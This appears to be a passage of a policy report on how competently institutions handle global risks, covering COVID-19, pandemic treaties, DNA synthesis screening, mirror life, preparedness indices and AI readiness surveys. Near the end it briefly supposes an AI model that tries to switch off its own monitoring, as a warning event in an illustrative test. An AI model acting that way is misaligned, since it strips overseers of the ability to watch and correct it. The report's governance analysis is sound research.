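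The other reading is that governments can build competence by making action cheap. The low cost of replacing CFCs resulted partly from policy. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans gave companies a reason to look for substitutes and left them with less to lose from a treaty. It came nine years before the Montreal Protocol, when the science was still in dispute. Solar power became cheap in a similar way. In the 2000s Germany guaranteed producers of solar electricity far more than the market price, and Chinese factories expanded to meet the demand. German households paid for the guarantee through their electricity bills, long before solar power made economic sense for most other countries.

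Both readings are partly right. Governments seldom act for long against the interests of their most powerful companies and voters, but they can change those interests. As Sunstein warns, general lessons from only two cases need care. Still, only the second reading accounts for the fact that the cost of a solution depends partly on what institutions did earlier.

A cheap alternative also doesn't remove all opposition. DuPont could switch from selling one chemical to another, but a coal miner or an oil-exporting state can't switch to solar panels so easily, and will resist the change even if it costs everyone else little. Mohamed Adow, who runs the think tank Power Shift Africa, says in National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* (2026) that technology is "racing ahead while political leadership is dragging its feet".

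Making action cheap also takes time. Even for ozone, a favourable case, 13 years passed between the hypothesis and the treaty. Solar power needed several decades of research and subsidies before it could compete with coal. Climate change is slow enough to allow such delays, although they increase the damage. If a danger were likely to arrive within five years and do irreversible harm, governments would probably have to restrain the main actors while doing so was still expensive, which they have not managed with fossil fuels.

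## Pandemics and synthetic biology

Governments took 13 years to get from the first warning about CFCs to a treaty, but in a pandemic they have a few weeks to act. In early 2020, COVID-19 infections doubled about every three days in many countries, so a government that waited a week faced an outbreak five times as large, and one that waited a month faced one about a thousand times as large.

### Warnings and the first weeks

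The COVID-19 pandemic was foreseeable. A related coronavirus had caused SARS, which killed almost 800 people in 2003. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel convened by the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO), warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. A month later, Johns Hopkins University and two partners had officials and executives rehearse their response to an imaginary coronavirus pandemic. But finance ministers couldn't tell from such warnings which year to spend money on preparations. Several governments had also prepared for the wrong disease, including Britain, whose plan was for influenza.

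On 31 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. A few days later, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues privately. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by early January, but it became public only on 11 January, when a team from Shanghai published it without official permission. The Chinese government confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and closed off Wuhan three days later. The WHO's advisers were divided that week, and the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. An independent panel set up at the request of the WHO's members later concluded that it could have done so about a week earlier. The panel was harsher about February 2020, which it called a lost month in which most governments waited to see what would happen.

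Testing shows how much the rules mattered. German researchers published a design for a test in mid-January. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made its own, and many of the kits it sent out in early February gave unreliable results. Other American laboratories needed a regulator's permission to use their own tests, and the regulator relaxed this requirement only on 29 February. For most of February the United States, which the best-known index had ranked first in the world for preparedness, had little ability to track its own outbreak. South Korea approved a commercial test on 4 February. It had changed its rules after MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people there in 2015.

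South Korean officials had recently learned from a smaller disaster, though they were not obviously more capable than American officials. Taiwan, which SARS had hit badly, began checking passengers from Wuhan on the day the outbreak was announced. The early failures elsewhere were therefore avoidable, but the countries that avoided them had often needed a bad outbreak of their own first, which is discouraging.

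### Eleven months to a vaccine

Scientists and manufacturers did far better. The American company Moderna and its government partners settled on a vaccine design two days after the genome was published, and gave a volunteer the first dose on 16 March. On 2 December, less than 11 months after the genome was published, Britain authorised the vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech. The fastest vaccine before then, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

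This speed depended on decades of research into coronaviruses and into messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule both vaccines use to carry instructions to the body's cells. It also depended on governments' willingness to pay for vaccines before anyone knew which would work. The United States committed more than $10 billion in advance so that factories could start production during the trials. Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses in 2021. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccination prevented almost 20 million deaths in its first year.

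Sharing the vaccines went much worse. COVAX, an international scheme to supply every country, aimed for two billion doses in 2021 but delivered about half that. Richer countries had already signed contracts with the manufacturers, and India, whose factories COVAX relied on, halted most exports during a severe wave of infections that spring. By the end of the year, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with about a tenth in low-income countries. The Imperial researchers estimated that some 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met the WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by then.

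The WHO estimates that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic, with a plausible range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. Governments had reported only 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19. The larger figure includes people who died of other causes because hospitals were full, and subtracts deaths that lockdowns prevented, for example on the roads. It relies on modelling, since many countries don't keep complete records of deaths.

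Barrett's categories explain much of this pattern. Inventing a vaccine takes one excellent laboratory and one rich customer, but stopping a virus early requires the government that first finds it, and then nearly all the others, to act quickly and honestly.

### What governments did with the warning

COVID-19 was a warning shot, the term catastrophic risk researchers use for a visible, survivable incident that shows a larger danger is real. Governments responded by amending the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks, to add a higher level of alert. In May 2025 the WHO's members also adopted a Pandemic Agreement.

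The WHO Pandemic Agreement isn't in force because member states put off the hardest part. Countries are supposed to share samples and genomes of dangerous new pathogens quickly, and in return get a fair share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. An annex will set out the details, and countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). Negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026. A ninth round of talks made progress but ended on 13 November without a final text, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds are due between January and March, and the new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS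 Annex* (2026). Sixty countries would then have to ratify the agreement, so it can't take effect until well over seven years after the outbreak in Wuhan.

Richer and poorer countries both have understandable reasons for holding out. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article hostile to the agreement, reports that participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their production during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it free. Richer countries want companies to be able to use genetic sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. But nobody can hold an anonymous user to a promise about vaccines, and a poorer country loses its bargaining power once it publishes a genome. However, vaccine developers could start so early in 2020 because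 one team published a genome without conditions, and a system that rewarded countries for withholding genomes could cause more deaths than it prevented.

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the WHO, told negotiators in November, "The deadline is not May. The deadline is the next pandemic." The United States will not take part in the negotiations because it left the organisation in January 2026.

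Funding has also been short. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that pandemic preparation needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which governments created that year to help fill the gap, awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants. The International Monetary Fund estimated the output lost to COVID-19 by 2024 at $13.8 trillion. If a pandemic that costly comes once a century, the average loss is $138 billion a year, and the extra $10.5 billion would pay for itself by reducing the damage by about 8%, even without counting the lives saved. No one knows how much it would reduce the damage, but 8% seems a modest target, so the funding gap may be a good example of institutional inadequacy.

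The United States has even cut back on mRNA vaccines, the part of the COVID-19 response that worked best. In August 2025 its health department cancelled nearly $500 million of projects to develop them, arguing that they protect poorly against respiratory infections. Their protection does weaken as a virus changes, but no other kind of vaccine was ready sooner in 2020.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

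Scientists sometimes make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious to study how it might evolve. They still disagree about whether COVID-19 started with infected animals or a laboratory accident. Either way, there is a case for caution in such research, because SARS escaped from laboratories several times in 2003 and 2004.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could have serious consequences for society because it makes an organism more harmful, helps it spread, or helps it resist vaccines or drugs. Researchers first decide whether their own work counts. An independent board will review borderline projects and may audit up to a quarter of the researchers who say their work doesn't count. Anyone who fails to recognise and report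 such work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology considers the definitions so broad that the ban will impede work on future outbreaks. The society would rather the government funded safer laboratories and better training. It is too early to tell whether the ban will do so, because agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish their detailed rules. An earlier suspension of funding applies until they do. A larger weakness, acknowledged in a footnote to the policy, is that stopping privately funded work will require a new law.

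### More people able to cause harm

An engineered pandemic requires somebody both willing and able to start one. Progress in biology probably has little effect on how many people are willing, but it increases the number who are able. Machines and commercial services now do steps that used to require years of training, and both get cheaper each year.

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) draws on a 2014 study by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley to explain why bioweapons have been rare. According to the study, skill has so far mattered more than materials. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for instance, had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts to cause mass deaths with biological agents failed. Clancy expects AI to lower this skill barrier, though he is unsure how far written advice can replace laboratory practice.

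The risk of a catastrophe rises with the number of groups that have the skills to cause one, even if no individual group becomes more dangerous. Suppose each such group has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, by malice or by accident. The risk over a decade is then about 1% with 100 groups and about 63% with 10,000. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out better defences, although the same progress that helps an attacker also makes it easier to detect outbreaks and design vaccines.

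Clancy's best evidence on the size of the risk is a 2022 forecasting tournament. About half the participants were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events up to about a year ahead, and the rest were mostly experts on particular risks. The table gives their median estimates, after much debate, of the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years.

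| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineered, superforecasters** | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| **Engineered, experts** | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| **Natural, superforecasters** | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| **Natural, experts** | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

A pandemic that killed one per cent of humanity would kill more than 80 million people, over five times the WHO's estimate of deaths in the first two years of COVID-19. Superforecasters thought an engineered pandemic on this scale was half as likely as a natural one by 2030, but slightly more likely by 2100. Experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about extinction. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. Neither group has a record of predicting events this rare, so it is hard to tell whose forecasts are more reliable.

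This disagreement affects what governments should do. In Clancy's main model, the benefits of faster science outweigh the extra deaths from misused biology unless those deaths exceed about 0.15% of the population each year, well above what either group expected. The case for slowing science in general therefore depends on the small chance that misused biology ends civilisation. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Narrow safeguards are easier to justify, because they can reduce the danger while keeping most of the benefits.

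### A treaty without inspectors

The oldest safeguard is the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. Nearly every country has joined it and promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the convention has no inspectors to check whether they comply.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention at the start and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the truth came out only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

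Governments spent six years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing companies' trade secrets. The objections had some merit, because vaccine factories use much of the same equipment as weapons programmes, and a dangerous laboratory can be small. But the Chemical Weapons Convention faces similar problems, and its inspectorate has a staff of several hundred. Toby Ord wrote in 2020 that the biological convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

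The Biological Weapons Convention has probably helped to make these weapons disreputable, but few governments had much to gain from a contagious weapon anyway. The convention is less useful against terrorists, though its members are supposed to outlaw such weapons at home.

### Screening DNA orders

People who want to modify an organism usually order the DNA from a company, which gives governments a convenient place to have orders checked. The company can compare each one with a list of known dangers and ask who the customer is.

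*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the development of American screening of synthetic nucleic acid orders as a series of reactions to events. In 2002 researchers built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and within a few years companies were screening orders voluntarily. In 2024 the White House told scientists with federal life sciences grants to buy only from suppliers that screen (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). A new administration ordered a replacement in May 2025 and published it on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline.

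The new policy is stronger. Suppliers will have to use screening systems that a government laboratory has tested, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats. They must also verify their customers and report suspicious orders. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that an approved system hasn't cleared. A whole university can lose its funding if one researcher breaks the rules. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It applies only to people and organisations that receive federal research money. The White House can attach conditions to grants without Congress, but it can't bind private buyers in the same way.

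Screening DNA orders costs money and causes delays, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer. Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, describes this problem in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and wants the government to require all suppliers to screen. In June 2026 other American manufacturers signed an open letter asking for the same requirement, as did Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

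The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening of all orders and customers. Neither it nor a similar bill in the House of Representatives has passed, and both will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. The regulation has support from the industry and both parties, which makes it about as easy to pass as regulation gets, so the delay is stronger evidence against Congress's competence than a failure to pass carbon taxes would be.

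Suppliers in other countries could still sell without screening, though Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. The Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions worked similarly. Screening will also have to improve, because AI can now help design sequences that look unlike anything on a list of known dangers.

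### Asilomar and mirror life

Biologists have twice held back from potentially dangerous research before anyone was hurt. In 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, nearly all complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US government turned their recommendations into rules for its grantees the next year, and relaxed the rules later when the feared accidents did not happen.

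Asilomar was a favourable case. The field was small and mostly publicly funded, and the pause lasted only months. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and Soviet scientists attended while their government was starting a secret programme to use the new techniques for weapons. It is also unclear how much harm the pause prevented, since the experiments turned out to be safer than Berg and his colleagues had feared.

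The recent case is mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known organisms use the same set. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite set. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making one, though they thought the technology was at least ten years away. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had previously regarded it as a long-term goal.

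Researchers soon met in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to discuss the warning. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal agencies from funding research to create mirror organisms. In the same month, the research institute RAND published a strategy to prevent anyone from making them. RAND's *Mirror Life* explains that regulators can't wait for problems to appear before correcting them, because the knowledge needed to copy and modify a first organism could spread too fast to contain.

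kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British government advisers are unsure how dangerous mirror bacteria would be, since their reversed structure might help them evade the immune system but also make them worse at infecting ordinary cells. Nobody can settle this by building one, which is a reason to hold back but also means that the evidence for the warning will stay indirect.

Mirror life may be the clearest example of biologists renouncing a technology before it exists. It is also a counterexample to the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 claim, quoted by Clancy, that useful and harmful techniques "lie everywhere so close together" that no one can separate them. The proposed line is fairly clear. Scientists may make individual mirror molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs, but not an organism that reproduces. For the research in between, however, RAND's *Mirror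 life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide what to restrict.

Giving up mirror bacteria was also a small sacrifice, because no company was selling them and few careers depended on them. Biologists have found it much harder to give up work they already do. In 2012 influenza researchers paused experiments on making bird flu more contagious among mammals, but resumed them after a year. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, complains that two prominent microbiologists who reject mirror organisms have long defended such experiments. He thinks the experiments fail the tests the two apply to mirror life, such as whether a problem needs solving to protect people and whether scientists can reduce the risk.

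## Measuring institutional competence

In February 2020, American officials couldn't supply a reliable test for COVID-19, yet American money helped bring vaccines to market faster than ever before. Anyone who wants to call a country's institutions good or bad can find a case that fits. Choosing a measure in advance would make it harder to pick only the cases that support a preferred conclusion.

A measure of institutional competence needs a well-defined task, a scale, and evidence that lower scores go with worse performance. Credit ratings for governments have all three. A government either repays its lenders on time or doesn't, and decades of records show that governments rated near the bottom of the scale default more often. But that evidence doesn't show that the scale works for other tasks. The same agencies applied it to bundles of American mortgages, and an official inquiry into the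 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

Global catastrophes are too rare to have left a comparable record. Researchers can instead measure how well governments work in general, or measure readiness for a smaller danger and check the scores against what happened.

### Indices of good government

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators rate more than 200 countries and territories on six aspects of government: accountability to citizens, political stability, effectiveness, quality of regulation, rule of law and control of corruption. The Bank's researchers collect existing ratings from more than 30 sources, including surveys of companies and households and the judgements of commercial risk analysts. They model each rating as the true quality of government plus an error. They then average the ratings, giving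 more weight to sources that agree closely with the others, and give each score a margin of error.

Sources can agree because they share a mistake. For example, several analysts may rate a country's officials highly because they know the country is rich and orderly, without having seen the officials deal with anything difficult.

Indices of state capacity rely more on what governments manage to do. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman (2021) combined 21 indicators of whether states can raise taxes, keep order and administer their policies, and estimated the single underlying quality that best explains them. Colin O'Reilly and Ryan Murphy's index goes back to 1789 and uses ratings by experts on each country. Such indices often include tax revenue as a share of national income, which is easy to compare across countries, but a government that keeps taxes low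 because voters prefer it will look weak. A high score also does not guarantee good judgement, as the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme showed.

These national scores don't add up to a score for humanity. In the form most researchers have used, the World Bank's scores average zero across the world every year. If every government became much worse overnight, the average would still be zero. The indicators' designers defended this by saying that their sources showed no clear worldwide trend, but a fixed average can't show whether civilisation is becoming more competent.

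An absolute scale would not solve the problem either. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index rates countries' readiness for epidemics from 0 to 100. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) reports that scores in the 2021 edition ran from 16.0 to 75.9, with an average of 45.2 when weighted by population. That average does not describe the world's ability to invent a vaccine, which depends mostly on the countries near the top, or to contain an outbreak, which depends mostly on those near the bottom.

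National scores also leave out relations between governments, such as whether two capable states are racing to build a dangerous technology. They omit most company decisions and international bodies such as the WHO.

### Did the best-prepared countries do better?

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index is the best test case because it came out in October 2019, a few months before the pandemic. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Economist Intelligence Unit assessed 195 countries on 140 questions, mostly using public documents. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, ahead of Britain with 77.9. President Trump held up a chart of the ranking at a White House briefing in February 2020. By the end of 2021, COVID-19 had killed more than 800,000 people in the United States and about 50 in New Zealand, which ranked 35th.

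The detailed scores did show some American weaknesses. The United States ranked 175th for access to healthcare, for instance, but that was one of 34 indicators and barely affected its total score.

Two countries are weak evidence, but early studies of many countries also found that those with higher scores had reported more infections and deaths. In *Is it possible to prepare for a pandemic?*, the economists Robert Omberg and Alex Tabarrok (2022) found that almost no part of the index was associated with fewer infections, fewer deaths or a shorter pandemic, although countries with greater state capacity tended to do better. They suggested that the index might be measuring the wrong things, or that preparation might be a global public good. If one country's laboratories help everyone, comparing countries won't show the benefit.

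A study in *The Lancet* by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) covered 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for factors such as age, it also found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and each other, and where there was less corruption. The study estimated that the world might have had 13% fewer infections if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40% fewer (with a plausible range of 24% to 51%) if the same were true of trust in other people.

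Those percentages hold only if trust itself reduced infections. But people may trust a government because it is competent, in which case raising trust without improving the government would achieve little. Part of this account also conflicts with Omberg and Tabarrok, who found that a lack of trust did not explain the poor American result.

### Counting the dead properly

Comparing countries by reported deaths is unfair to those that keep good records. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* estimates that there were 18.2 million excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) by the end of 2021, while governments had reported 5.94 million deaths from COVID-19. Some countries with weak testing and death registration missed nearly all of theirs. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* finds that a country's GHS score for detecting outbreaks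 best predicted how many of its excess deaths went unexplained in the first wave. Countries with high scores also tended to have older populations, and the virus reached them earlier.

Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for both under-reporting and age. They used estimates of excess deaths for 183 countries from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research centre. For each country, they calculated how many people would have died if everyone had faced the American death rate for their age, then divided its excess deaths by that number.

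For example, suppose the American excess death rate is 1% for old people and 0.1% for everyone else. At those rates, a country with two million old people and eight million younger ones would expect 28,000 excess deaths. A country of the same size with only 200,000 old people would expect 11,800. If each country had 20,000 excess deaths, their overall rates would be equal, but the ratio of actual to expected deaths would be 0.71 in the older country and 1.69 in the younger one. The younger country would have done much worse given the age of its population.

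Before the adjustment for age, countries with higher GHS scores had slightly more excess deaths, but the correlation was 0.11 and could easily be chance. After the adjustment, they had fewer deaths, with a correlation of −0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries. In a second analysis that allowed for national income, a country with five more points on the index had a ratio about 0.21 lower, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.35. That is a sizeable difference given the population-weighted average ratio of 1.79.

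The paper also gives correlations for parts of the index, where a more negative number means a closer link between a good score and fewer deaths.

| Part of the index | Correlation with age-adjusted deaths |
|---|---|
| **Government effectiveness** | −0.60 |
| **Adequate infrastructure** | −0.52 |
| **Public confidence in government** | −0.37 |
| **Emergency planning** | −0.27 |
| **Strength of laboratories** | −0.14 |
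| **Rehearsing emergency plans** | −0.12 |
| **Running emergency operations** | −0.03 |
| **Access to healthcare** | +0.14 |

The last four are too small to distinguish from chance. Apart from emergency planning, the steps a health ministry would take specifically to prepare for a pandemic rank near the bottom of the table, and general qualities of the state rank at the top. Ledesma and colleagues conclude that preparation works, but their detailed results look much like Omberg and Tabarrok's.

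There are other reasons for caution. According to the GHS Index website, some of the researchers came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had helped create the index. They reported that the result disappeared when they replaced IHME's estimates with those of the WHO or *The Economist*. They attributed this to the other two relying more heavily on reported deaths, which would bring back the problem of poor records. But for countries without good records, IHME had to estimate deaths from other facts about the country. If some of those facts are signs of a weak health system, its model could have produced part of the correlation. The WHO's estimate for the same two years is more than three million deaths lower than IHME's, and nobody knows which is right.

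PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, reports that after allowing for income and corruption, higher GHS scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality in countries with land borders, but not in islands. Islands can keep a virus out by stopping flights and ships, which may explain the difference. The IHME estimates show fewer deaths than normal in Iceland, Australia, Singapore, New Zealand and Taiwan, all of them islands. A measure of competence will overstate how well New Zealand's government performed unless it accounts for this geographic advantage.

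Better-prepared countries appeared to do worse in early comparisons largely because those comparisons ignored age and uncounted deaths. A high GHS score may have saved lives, but that conclusion depends on which estimate of deaths one accepts. The most dependable result is that countries with effective and honest governments tended to do better, since researchers found it using different methods and different outcome measures. But even this is only an association. Effective governments are usually found in rich countries, and the −0.60 in the table is not adjusted for income.

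If the association reflects real competence, it is encouraging, because skill at ordinary government would then have helped with a danger that few officials had faced before, and might help with AI too. But government effectiveness accounts for only about a third of the differences between countries. A correlation also can't show whether any country did well enough, since the index could have predicted which governments failed worst even if all of them had failed.

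### Measures for AI

Researchers cannot check measures of readiness for advanced AI against a real AI catastrophe, because none has happened. Two recent attempts show how much progress they have made despite this.

The first is the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), proposed by researchers at institutions including the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. AI companies already test what their models can do, but the same model is more dangerous in a country with poor defences, so the framework assesses a country's vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability means background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy dependence on digital services. Coping capacity is the ability to respond to a shock and recover from it straight away. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures that make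 the next shock less likely or less damaging.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia for two dangers: AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI-assisted chemical or biological attacks. The table gives some of the results.

| | Chemical and biological attacks | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability** | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6 | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees hit, against an OECD average of 19.5% |
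| **Coping capacity** | 100% on the GHS Index for real-time disease surveillance | A national response centre that operates day and night |
| **Adaptive capacity** | 50% on the GHS Index for oversight of dangerous research | 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024 |

Gandhi and colleagues did not combine these measures into a total, and it is hard to see how they could have. The GHS Index ranks Australia's health system fifth in the world for capacity, but the number of hospital beds suggests that it has much less capacity than similar countries. Australia scored only 50% for research oversight, which was still the second-highest score in the world, and it did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Gandhi and colleagues say that without a baseline they can't tell whether Australia is resilient enough. Their data were also uneven. One entry for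 Australia's plan for chemical and biological incidents is a B−, apparently awarded by the AI model Claude.

The exercise produced a useful list of things for Australia to fix, including medical stockpiles and government cybersecurity. But many of the figures come from the GHS Index, so the dispute about whether that index predicts anything also applies to the framework. The framework also leaves out the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Gandhi and colleagues considered including this risk, but thought the definitions were not yet good enough. The omission is serious because loss of control is the danger that made Muehlhauser doubt society's competence.

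The second attempt is a survey of 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and the report's researchers also work in China. They looked for public evidence, up to the end of August 2026, on 130 yes-or-no points, such as whether a country has a law requiring companies to report AI incidents. These points feed into 22 indicators, each with five grades from S (best) to D.

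Each grade requires a set combination of facts, and the top grades often require evidence that officials have used a rule. For example, a country gets an A for incident reporting if it has an official channel for reports, a legal duty to make them, and a public record since 2024 of officials dealing with an actual incident. A country with the channel and the duty but no such record gets a B. Only six of the 24 countries got an A or an S.

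The researchers treat those two grades as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". For each of the survey's six areas, the table gives the rarest arrangement and the share of grades that reached this level.

| Area | S or A | Rarest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| **Institutions and organisation** | 51% | Resources and ability to carry out policy (7 of 24 countries) |
| **Monitoring, warning and response** | 44% | Registering AI systems and auditing their activity (6) |
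| **International cooperation** | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| **Verification and compliance** | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| **Technical safety and evaluation** | 34% | Reducing risks and controlling deployment (5) |
| **Accountability** | 27% | Oversight of data, supply chains and open-source AI (5) |

By contrast, 16 of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for setting technical standards. Governments seem to have found it easier to write standards than to stop a dangerous system or tell their neighbours about an accident. This fits Barrett's view that setting standards is the easiest kind of global problem to solve.

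The percentages are less informative than they look. Working controls on deployment in five of the 24 countries might be enough if those five include the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, and nearly useless otherwise. European Union law counts separately for France, Germany and Italy, so one regulation can raise three grades. The survey leaves out military AI. It also includes the caveat that a country may have an arrangement even if no evidence of it was found, so countries that publish little are probably graded too low.

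The choice of indicators reflects opinions about good regulation. For example, countries earn credit for making companies register AI systems with the government, as China does. People who think registration is useless bureaucracy would grade differently. Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, were among the contributors. More importantly, nobody has shown that countries with better grades will do better in an emergency. The GHS Index also measured many arrangements that looked sensible, but several had little connection with how many people died.

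### Forecasting as a test of judgement

Forecasting tournaments have a clear standard of success, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. Many use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters who pretend to be more certain than they are therefore risk a large penalty.

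The pandemic forecasts earlier in this report come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which put 59 questions to 170 people. As Clancy describes it, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged the groups so that the two sides could argue, and finally showed each group what the others had said. Participants could change their forecasts at every stage, and typically spent dozens of hours on the task. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions due to resolve by 2024 and 2030. For some questions, they also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Rewarding these predictions gives forecasters a reason to take questions about the distant future seriously, but it doesn't test whether the group's forecasts are right.

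Some of the earlier questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reported in 2025 that the superforecasters had put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard that July. The Brier scores for those forecasts are about 0.95 and 0.84, which are very poor. One question is far too few to judge any forecaster, but the result suggests that a strong record of forecasting ordinary political and economic events may not extend to progress in AI.

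Forecasting tournaments test only part of what institutions have to do. A health ministry could employ excellent forecasters and still fail to order tests, or a cautious rule could save it from poor forecasts. The 2022 participants were also individuals, though institutions could take the same test by publishing probabilities for events in their own field, as some central banks do for inflation. Few regulators or AI companies regularly publish probabilities for the accidents they are supposed to prevent, so outsiders can't tell whether their judgement is good.

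### An illustration of a test that could fail

One could apply the same scoring to what institutions do. The following design is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose researchers choose ten national health agencies and define a warning in advance as a WHO report that a new respiratory virus is spreading between people in at least two countries. They also define an action, such as supplying a working test to laboratories in every region of the country, and set a deadline of 21 days. They use a published formula to turn each agency's score on some index into a probability that the agency will meet the deadline. They register the ten predictions with a third party and wait for a warning.

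Suppose the formula gives the five agencies with the best scores an 80% chance each and the other five a 30% chance. If four of the top five and one of the bottom five meet the deadline, the predictions have an average Brier score of 0.165, which beats the 0.25 from predicting 50% every time. If only two of the top five and three of the bottom five succeed, the score is 0.365, and the index has failed. A tougher comparison would be a formula that uses only national income, because an index that can't beat it isn't worth answering 140 questions about each country.

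The same approach could work for AI. The warning might be a developer's report to a regulator that one of its models had tried to switch off its own monitoring. The researchers would name the company, the regulator and perhaps a foreign government, and predict whether each would take a specific step by a set date. For example, they might predict whether the company would restrict the model within three days and whether the regulator would tell other governments within two weeks. Basing the predictions on the grades in the 24-country survey would test those grades for the first time.

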